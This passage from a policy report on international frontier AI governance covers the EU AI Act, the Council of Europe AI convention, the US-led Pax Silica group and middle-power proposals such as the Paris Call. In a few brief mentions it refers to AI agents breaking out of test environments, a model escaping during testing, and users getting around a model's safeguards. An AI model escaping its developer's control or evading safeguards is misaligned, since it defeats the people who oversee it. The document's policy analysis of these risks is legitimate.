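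The Act does not cover AI systems whose only purpose is defence or national security, such as one built for an intelligence service. If a company sells a model to both hospitals and armies, the rules still apply to its civilian use. Each member state keeps sole responsibility for its national security under the EU treaties, and governments would probably not have accepted majority voting on AI without this exclusion. Because of the exclusion, the Commission has no authority over some of the most dangerous uses, such as a government's own cyberattacks.

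### How far EU rules reach outside Europe

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the way EU rules spread through trade. Companies can adopt the European standard worldwide to avoid running two systems, and governments can copy the law. The AI Act also applies directly to a developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that offers a model in Europe.

Whether companies apply a European rule in other markets depends largely on which part of the product it affects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing arguments about AI. The first is that AI rules differ from data-protection law, which forced companies to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, so that keeping a weaker version for other markets saved them little. An AI company can sell the same model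 everywhere and give only its European customers the full paperwork. The second argument is that the code of practice sets safety measures for the model itself, and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

The second argument seems stronger for frontier models. A company that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons is unlikely to remove that training for customers in Brazil. But a company can also choose not to release a model in Europe. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty there.

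Other governments have copied the EU's rules less than supporters hoped. Schwab and colleagues searched the rules of 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models. Chatham House also finds that the Brussels Effect has yet to appear in AI, and that many possible imitators have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with Washington or Beijing.

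These findings do not cover the United States. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison showing that the law defines harms differently from the AI Act. Laws with similar aims can develop separately, and California has the advantage of regulating companies based there.

### The Council of Europe's convention

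The Council of Europe offers another route to binding rules, through a treaty that states outside the region can join. Its 2001 convention on cybercrime is a promising precedent and now has parties on several continents, including the United States and Japan. In 2022 the Council set up a committee to draft a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The 46 member states, the EU and 11 other states took part, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Schwab and colleagues note that five of the 11 were Latin American and none was African.

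The Commission and the United States dominated the talks, as Hoxtell (2025) found in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study based partly on interviews with people involved. The Commission did not want a treaty that conflicted with its unfinished AI Act, so it slowed the process until the member states gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022. American officials had no comprehensive law at home to guide them and wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI. Many European governments preferred a modest treaty with many members to a demanding one with few. They gave up little, since the AI Act would bind their own companies anyway.

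An early draft covered public bodies and private companies equally. By January 2024 the talks had reached a stalemate over whether to include companies. The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private firms, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Only Britain had a vote, but the treaty was meant to be global and needed all their signatures. The European Commission opposed an automatic exemption for companies but supported one for national security and defence, as Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* explains.

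In the final text, each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU also chose the first, through the AI Act. States may exclude AI that protects national security from the convention. In EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law criticised this concession as a significant flaw.

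The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and, as far as public records show, is not yet in force. It will take effect just over three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament consented in March by 455 votes to 101, and the EU completed ratification on 15 May.

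The Council of the European Union decided in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the Union should join the treaty, not its member states, because the treaty overlaps so heavily with EU law. Three ratifications must come from members of the Council of Europe, and the Union's does not count toward these because it is not a member. Since the 27 EU states are staying out, the three must come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Once the treaty is in force, the Union will ask for 27 votes in the conference of its parties. If it fails to get them, the Commission should propose letting the EU member states join too. The parties will settle the voting rules by consensus, so a single party could block the Union's request.

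Some of the delay is routine domestic procedure. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis that draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, adds a political reason. Governments already get credit for signing the first binding AI treaty, and ratifying it would start the conference of the parties, which would interpret the treaty and monitor how they carried it out. Even without ratifying, signatories have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The cybercrime convention also took more than two and a half years to come into force under the same five-ratification rule, so the delay alone does not make the AI treaty a failure.

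The Council of Europe's AI convention will have little effect on frontier developers, because the Union will implement it exclusively through existing laws, mainly the AI Act, and other parties can choose light measures for companies. It could do more for people whose governments use AI to decide benefit claims or prison sentences. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effectiveness but thinks its flexible principles could help it adapt to new technology.

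### Objections to the European approach

Critics complain first about cost. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report on Europe's economy that heavy digital regulation was holding back its young companies. Viola answers that industry itself wants the trust that rules create. A stronger reply is that the strictest duties on models apply only to very large ones, and any company with the money to train such a model can also afford to test it. The objection has more force for high-risk systems, where a small software firm may need lawyers and paperwork before its first sale. The Union has given everyone more time to comply with the rules for these systems.

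American pressure is a harder objection to answer. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies. In December the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under a different law, and weeks later the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. Supporters reply that the Commission issued the fine despite the threats and has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. But neither step would hurt an American company much, and the Commission has not ordered a leading American model off the European market, which would be a far more serious test.

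Chatham House sees a wider retreat by the Union from safety towards "competitiveness", driven by industry lobbying, fear of Washington and worries about growth. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks the AI Act has faltered and that enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. In his view, countries without such developers would do better to govern how people use AI. The Omnibus supports part of this account, but the Commission's powers over frontier models took effect on schedule and it used them within a month.

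The most serious objection is that no frontier developer is under EU jurisdiction. Mistral releases capable models, but Schwab and colleagues place it below their threshold for frontier developers, which is 10^26 training calculations. The Union can therefore keep a dangerous model off its market, but it cannot stop an American or Chinese company from training one. Supporters reply that few companies would give up customers in 27 countries, and that a regulator with no national champion to protect is free to be strict. The second point is hard to reconcile with what France and Germany did for Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023. The first applies only to models that a company wants to sell in the EU. A model that escapes during testing in California can attack a computer in Paris even if its developer never planned to offer it in Europe.

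## The case for a small group led by the United States

The American government has direct authority over most frontier developers, which the European Union lacks. Supporters of a small group led by the United States would therefore start with the United States and add the few allies whose chips, machinery or expertise the leading developers need. These governments would agree on tests and security rules, then offer other countries access to the best technology if they accept the same rules.

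### Naím's argument for small numbers

The political economist Miles Kahler coined the word "minilateralism" in 1992, according to *New Multilateralism* (2021). Moisés Naím, then editor of *Foreign Policy* magazine, popularised it in a 2009 essay, after years of deadlock in large international negotiations. He wanted governments to stop trying to get nearly 200 countries to agree and instead invite "the smallest possible number of countries needed to have the largest possible impact" on a problem. He called this the "magic number" and put it at about 20 for climate change, because the 20 largest polluters produced roughly three quarters of greenhouse gas emissions. In a later article for the Carnegie Endowment (2013), his examples included the 20 largest consumers of endangered fish.

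Naím expected the countries left out to call this undemocratic. He answered that they could join a deal once it existed, and that the usual alternative was no deal. *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009), a reply on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticized him for all but ignoring norms and legality. A group of 20 can change what its own members do, but it has no legal authority over anyone else, which is a problem if it also needs outsiders to change their behavior.

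Under Naím's test, the smallest group that could manage frontier AI risks worldwide would seem to need both the United States and China, since they have most of the computing power. A coalition without China passes the test only for narrower problems, such as keeping American models away from terrorists or protecting the supply of chips.

Supporters think the narrower problem is still worth solving because most of the leading models are American. Tanner and colleagues record that the US government's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. If a few allies agreed on a common test of, for example, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, American officials could start using it under those agreements without waiting for a treaty. Allies could also share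 secret intelligence about how hostile states and criminals use AI, which no agency would give to a body of 193 states.

A small group can also offer newcomers early access to powerful models. An electricity company with such access, for example, can find and repair flaws in its software before attackers get a similar tool. The group could make access conditional on protecting the model from theft and reporting incidents.

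### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs*, a 2015 paper on climate policy by the economist William Nordhaus, shows why a reward or penalty might be necessary. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. Suppose ten identical countries could each spend $5 billion to prevent $20 billion of damage, spread equally among them. Each would get back only $2 billion from its own spending and so lose $3 billion. If all ten spent the money, each would gain $15 billion overall, but any one of them would gain more by letting the other nine pay. Every member has the same incentive, so a voluntary group shrinks until it asks for little more than its members would have done anyway.

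Nordhaus proposed a club whose members would each keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and penalize non-members with a uniform tariff on all imports from them. In the example above, a country would join once the tariffs cost it more than $3 billion.

He tested this in an economic model that divided the world into 15 regions, with target carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club that made serious cuts was stable. At a target of $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2 per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region. At $50 the tariff had to be around 5 per cent, and at $100 even 10 per cent did not produce wide participation, because for many countries cutting emissions cost more than losing some trade. A small penalty can therefore hold a large group together only if membership demands fairly little.

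### Chips, models and cloud services in place of a tariff

An AI coalition could withhold three things from outsiders. The most obvious is advanced chips, since American firms design most of them, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. The second is access to AI models, which a developer can switch off within hours. The third is cloud services, which let a company rent computing power in someone else's data centre without importing chips. In mid-November the US Commerce Department moved to limit remote access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, according to *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

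These penalties could hurt much more than a 2 per cent tariff, but they differ from Nordhaus's tariff in ways that weaken the analogy. Any country can escape his tariff by adopting the carbon price, which gives it a reason to join. The coalition that American executives have proposed would exclude China, whatever safety rules China adopted. Withholding chips might slow Chinese developers down, but it gives them no reason to test their models more carefully.

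A tariff also brings in revenue for the countries that charge it, while an export ban reduces their sales. The Dutch government is already unhappy about lost sales. The MATCH Act, which the US Congress is attaching to its annual defence bill, would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of older chipmaking machines in China. The Netherlands and France strongly oppose it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

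Outsiders can also develop their own chips, download capable open models that anyone can run, or retaliate. Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate, but China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Standard. The coalition's chipmakers need some of those minerals.

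The most important difference is that partial coverage may achieve much less for AI than for climate. A climate club that covers 90 per cent of emissions gets most of the benefit of covering them all, but one badly secured model outside an AI club could cause a disaster even if the club covers 90 per cent of developers.

### The Hiroshima code and the Évian lunch

The G7 was the first small group of governments to agree on rules for developers of advanced AI. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when Japan chaired the group, and its leaders published a code of conduct with 11 actions by the end of October. Developers that follow the code test their models before and after release, protect them against theft, publicly describe what the models can and cannot do, and work on ways to label AI-generated content.

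In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Companies answer a standard questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The scheme lets outsiders compare companies' stated practices, but nobody checks whether the answers are true, and a company that stops reporting loses little. The code is like a club in Nordhaus's model with a low carbon price and no tariff. His model suggests that such a club can attract members without changing their behaviour much.

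The G7 updated the reporting scheme in May 2026. A month later its leaders met in Évian-les-Bains, France, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues point out that none of them mentioned the Hiroshima process. The leaders did call for AI systems suited to children's ages and for joint action against AI-generated child abuse material. Their other talks on AI dealt mainly with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

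On 17 June France brought the heads of several AI companies to a private lunch with the leaders. Days earlier, the Trump administration had barred Anthropic from exporting its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. The administration had received reports that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026). Anthropic disabled access to both models.

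Most of what is known about the executives' proposals at the lunch comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the broadcaster CNBC. They said Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a coalition led by the United States. Amodei wanted it to organise access to frontier models and to trade chips and critical components without China, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). He also wanted members to work together against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and to cooperate on intelligence.

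PYMNTS counts OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who proposed the coalition, but most accounts name only Amodei and Hassabis. In remarks OpenAI gave to reporters, Altman asked for an international forum with "globally accepted standards for testing" and impartial analysis of risks, which could describe a much wider body than the coalition. InfoCom reports that he and Hassabis also suggested a technical standards organisation and an evaluation forum under American leadership, so the executives may not have agreed on who should belong.

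Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had earlier urged middle powers to work together against greater ones, but he reportedly accepted that the United States could lead. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to The Indian Express's *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that the lunch produced no binding outcome.

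### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

By then the United States had its own small group, Pax Silica. Its creator, State Department official Jacob Helberg, argued that the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, and that no existing group was designed to manage the AI economy. He also presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, a Polish report. Helberg thinks the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty" may encourage countries to waste money duplicating one another's technology.

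The group grew quickly. The United States and six other countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands attended without signing, according to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, but both have since joined. The Standard counted 26 signatories in November. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, has not signed but endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement.

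At the group's second summit, in June 2026, 35 governments signed a joint statement on "AI opportunity". They promised to support rules that encourage innovation and investment, to work together on energy, minerals and data centres, and to explore joint exports of AI technology. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions "secure and trusted" AI but contains no promise to test models. Helberg told the meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

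The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is more about security. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that they want to protect sensitive technology and the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power and communications networks. Sensitive technology is, roughly, any goods, software, materials or knowledge that would give a hostile actor a serious military or economic advantage.

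The signatories also resolved to set up working groups. A State Department note, reprinted with the declaration in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), lists five proposed subjects: policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, secure industrial and shipping hubs, and the security and resilience of AI. The text uses the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", which according to a footnote some participants take to mean artificial intelligence.

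By early December there seemed to be no public confirmation that the European Commission and the three EU states due to follow a week later had signed. The Commission had reservations about the vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the possible effect on the EU's freedom to regulate, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"*. These worries are reasonable because a government that signs now will learn only later which technologies the working groups consider sensitive.

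| Text | Signatories | Supply chains | Frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, October 2023 | G7 leaders | Little | Voluntary testing, security and reporting by developers |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, 26 by November 2026 | Reliable supplies of chips, minerals and energy | No testing duty |
| Joint statement on AI opportunity, June 2026 | 35 | Joint research, investment and exports | No testing duty |
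| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protection of technology and infrastructure | Protection against theft and misuse; one proposed working group |

Apart from the Hiroshima code, these texts deal mainly with who can obtain AI technology and how to keep supplies flowing. A country could honour all three Pax Silica texts and still allow a developer to release a model without testing it. Preventing theft helps with safety because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. It would not help if a model escaped its developer's control, and it is not yet clear whether the proposed working group on security and resilience will address that danger.

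The funding reflects the same priorities. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but public records do not show how much it has spent (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026). The department also offered up to $50 million for a system that would verify cargo in Panama and speed trusted shipments through customs. The system is currently meant to move chips faster, but it might eventually help governments trace where advanced chips go, which they would need to know to enforce limits on large training runs.

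### A club without China

Critics of a club without China worry that it could speed up the race it is meant to manage. Chinese developers who expect to lose access to foreign chips have more reason to build their own, and perhaps to skip safety work that delays a release. American companies can then point to Chinese progress as a reason not to slow down. The day after the San Francisco signing was announced, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, VOA reports.

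Supporters reply that a lead gives American companies time for safety testing. If Chinese developers are a year behind, an American company can test for three extra months and still release first. Export controls may preserve that margin. This is a good argument for controls if American companies would use the time for safety, but they also race against one another, and a longer lead over China does not relieve that pressure. Pax Silica's members have not asked them to slow down or test more.

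It is hard to tell from the record which effect is larger. American restrictions on chip sales to China began in 2022, long before Pax Silica, and Chinese companies already had strong commercial reasons to compete. Membership also has not stopped countries from engaging with China. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard. The United States has its own safety talks with China.

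Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects on different grounds. He argues that because the dangers cross the coalition's borders, inspectors need access to the places where they arise, including those in rival countries. He notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system were designed for rivals as well as friends. Amodei treats worldwide participation as a longer-term hope, so the two disagree partly about what should come first. Starting with allies is defensible if the coalition leaves a way for China to join later, which is harder if the coalition is defined by China's absence.

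### Dependence on one government

American policy can also change faster than an ally can adapt. The United States banned exports of Anthropic's models without warning countries that were using or planning to use them. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, reportedly said at the Évian lunch that democracies need access to such models to protect critical infrastructure. Even Britain, one of Pax Silica's first signatories, temporarily lost its early access for safety testing.

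Some people in the industry share these doubts. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a policy advocate told a private meeting in Ottawa that staff at leading American laboratories did not regard their government as a reliable, good-faith actor. The meeting's rules kept the speaker anonymous, so it is hard to know how common that view is.

Supporters can answer that these countries depend on American chips and models whether they join or not, and that members are at least heard. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines made roughly this argument in November, when he called Pax Silica his country's best opportunity to take part in the global discussion on AI, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). Student groups there fear Pax Silica will draw the country further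 into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and Indigenous groups fear losing land to a planned 1,620-hectare technology hub.

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that Washington has a commercial reason to behave better, because nobody will pay for American models that it might shut off overnight. The United States and the EU have begun talks on priority access to frontier models, according to the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun (*앤트로픽 CEO "AI로 분열 안 돼"…G7서 AI 수출통제 쟁점*). An agreement that guaranteed access and required notice before any cut-off would answer much of the objection. None of the Pax Silica texts offers either, so a member cannot be sure that accepting the club's duties will bring access.

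### Companies that help design their own regulator

Anthropic and Google would gain if a coalition kept Chinese rivals out of allied markets, and if governments adopted tests the two companies had helped write. Even strict tests might suit them, because a large developer can afford the cost more easily than a new competitor. Critics also see close ties between government officials and technology companies. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a hostile Spanish-language account, notes that Helberg used to work for Google and advised the head of Palantir, an American data and defence company.

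Amodei's proposed coalition could serve his interests and still be right, and he has also asked for rules that could hurt his own company. In a June essay that Ryan summarises, Amodei called for independent testing of powerful models and for governments to be able to block the release of any that failed. That makes it harder to dismiss his coalition as a plan to protect market share. However, Ryan finds the international half of the essay much weaker than the domestic half.

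Governments could let companies supply the technical evidence while officials choose the tests and the pass mark. They would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to disagree with the developers. The United States and Britain have some staff with this expertise, but many of the other Pax Silica members would probably have to rely on those two governments or on the companies.

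## The case for a coalition of middle powers

Countries that join an American-led group still depend on decisions made in Washington. Supporters of a middle-power coalition want them to organise with one another instead. These countries bear the risks of frontier AI without governing the companies that build it, and neither superpower has guaranteed them lasting access to its models. Each is too small to bargain alone, but together they have hundreds of millions of customers, many of the leading researchers, and factories that the chip industry cannot do without. They also have capital. Norway's sovereign wealth fund alone owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. Supporters think this is enough to make American and Chinese developers listen to the coalition.

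Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for the idea at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He argued that a country negotiating alone with a dominant power does so from weakness, and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating. He wanted middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons" and "hyperscalers", the companies that own the largest data centres. *Carney says his middle-powers doctrine is 'gaining real traction'* (Gowling, 2026) reports that by June he believed the idea was catching on, and he and Macron announced a pact between Canada and France on sharing intelligence.

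Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has backed two different projects for such a coalition. He helped write a plan for middle powers to build frontier models together. LawZero, the non-profit he founded to develop safer AI, endorsed the Paris declaration of November 2026, in which governments and companies promised common safety standards. Joint development would add a developer and common standards would restrain the existing ones, so a government could support either project without the other.

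### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest plan for joint development. Oxford University's AI governance programme published the paper, and its 29 authors include Bengio. It begins with a dilemma: a country that relies on foreign models gives the supplier the power to cut it off, copy its sensitive data or worsen the terms of trade, but avoiding those models may leave it behind economically and militarily.

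The authors reject three alternatives to a coalition. A country can buy access to closed models, which run on the developer's own computers, but the developer can end that access. It can download open models, but these trail the best closed ones by between three months and more than six, and some licences forbid military use. It can also back a national company, but few countries could sustain the cost. The authors also expected governments to restrict the most capable models on security grounds. Seven months later, the United States barred Anthropic from exporting its newest models.

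Pooling makes sense because training a model and running it have different costs. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. Training costs the same whether one country or twenty will use the result. Abecassis and colleagues projected the hardware and training costs of staying at the frontier:

| Year | Leading training run | Leading computing cluster |
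|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

The two columns overlap because the cost of a training run includes part of the cost of the cluster it uses. Ten equal partners would each pay about $2 billion for the 2028 cluster, before salaries. Leading laboratories may do several such runs a year. The projection simply assumes that costs keep growing at their past rates, 2.4 times a year for training and 1.9 times for clusters. The authors urge caution about the figures and report that Amodei had expected training runs to cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026.

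Membership would be open to "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The founders would decide which countries qualify. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or staff, much as members of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, pay according to their means. They would build a few shared facilities, fewer than one per member, so that enough good researchers worked in the same place. Other data centres could do some of the work remotely. The founders would choose whether to license the finished models to members, run them centrally or release them openly. Countries wanting a lighter commitment could join as research partners.

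The proposal sets no voting rule. It calls for appointed managers to run the project under the oversight of member states, without the "lengthy consensus processes" that slowed some earlier collaborations. CERN is a plausible model here too. Its council gives each member one vote and takes most decisions by simple majority, although it tries to get close to unanimity. But the coalition would face decisions that CERN's council does not, such as whether one member's army may use a product that another member's taxpayers helped to pay for, or whether to release a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. A government outvoted on questions like these might well leave and withdraw its data centres from the project.

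Some of the plan's optimism rests on a weak statistic. The paper notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that many could be "called home". That count includes anyone born in France or India who has spent a career in California, so it shows that these researchers have ties to middle powers but doesn't show that they would move.

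A successful partnership could also worsen the race between developers by adding a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would compete on trustworthiness and so draw researchers away from less careful companies. A public project without shareholders might manage that. But OpenAI and Anthropic also began with safety as part of their stated purpose, and competition has pressured both to release models quickly.

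### A capability club

The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, proposed a looser arrangement before India's AI summit in February 2026. Its *Capability club* suggests that the EU start a group with economies such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. By ECFR's count, the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, and the rest of the world released 13.

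Members would first run joint research programmes on routes to advanced AI that the big American laboratories have neglected, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world. France and Germany had already announced a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 to fund such work. Members would then share computing power. The EU would let partners use its planned "gigafactories", very large public-private data centres, in return for money and access to the partners' computers in Britain or Canada. Members would also offer their technology to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese products.

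ECFR would leave rules for later because most middle powers care more about innovation. It cites Japan's AI law, which aims mainly to promote the technology, and India's light-touch approach. Delaying rules makes the club easier to start, but for some time it would do little about dangerous models. The research strategy relies on unconventional methods to make frontier AI cheaper, but ECFR expects these methods will still need large amounts of computing power, which the members lack.

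So far, governments have been readier to fund their own companies than a joint one. Canada announced a 1.6 billion dollar investment in Cohere, a Toronto developer, shortly before its autumn budget, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Canada is therefore following the national-champion strategy that the Oxford paper describes as too expensive, although its prime minister argues hardest for countries to act together.

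### A coalition for safety standards

Common standards would cost far less. Members would agree on tests and on the results that make a model too dangerous to sell. Qualified evaluators would get access to models before release, and each member would require by law that models pass the tests before being sold in its market. If members recognised one another's results, a developer would need one evaluation instead of twenty. Members would also share reports of serious incidents. No one has worked out this design in as much detail as the Oxford plan, but most of its parts appear in two declarations from the autumn of 2026.

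The first is the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Norway's prime minister and Finland's president launched on 21 September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer. The leaders made three demands, according to the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
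2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

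The 22 original signatories were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and leaders from 20 countries. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Nine more states have joined since. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Days earlier, several AI executives had called for slower development, but the leaders did not.

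The range of countries is impressive for a text that asks for mandatory testing. But only governments can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to pass the necessary laws. Japan, South Korea and India were also missing at the launch, which left out much of Asia's chip industry and the world's most populous country.

### The Paris Call

Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers on 9 November, some in person and others by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories made commitments in three areas. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the most detailed account of them.

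Governments, developers and researchers will create a common framework for testing models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository so that outsiders can compare models.

On responsibility, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and to build ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. On information, the signatories will strengthen early warnings and incident reports and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels so that employees can report serious risks without losing their jobs.

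Sources differ on who signed the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society organisations. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names the same six countries and ten companies. The French presidency's communiqué mentioned seven companies, but these seem to be the ones whose executives attended. The Dutch government lists nine states, probably because the declaration was open to later signatures, but that does not explain why it lists only nine companies.

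Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but Canada's first list of endorsers did not include Britain, Japan or the United States. Global News, however, names Japan as an early endorser. Britain signed afterwards. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

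Official copies of the Paris text also differ in at least one word. In Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". Canada's copy omits verification. The copies may come from different drafts, but the difference would matter to a developer because verification would let outsiders check its promises.

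Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA, two of whose staff helped write the Oxford plan, thinks the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would fail without regulators to follow it up, as voluntary standards had before. His comparison is reasonable, since Google and Meta were among sixteen developers that made voluntary promises on frontier safety at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and neither signed in Paris.

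The Paris Call's signatories commit to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, but in a country that has set no standards for frontier models, there is nothing yet to comply with. The Call could still be useful if the common framework gives national authorities standards to adopt.

### Lithography machines, memory chips and market access

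Neither declaration says what the signatories would do if a developer refused to be tested. Middle powers do have things they could withhold, and three are mentioned most often.

The Dutch government requires licences to export ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced kind. Germany also has some influence, because Zeiss supplies the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers. But ASML builds part of the light source in San Diego, so the US government could retaliate by cutting off American components.

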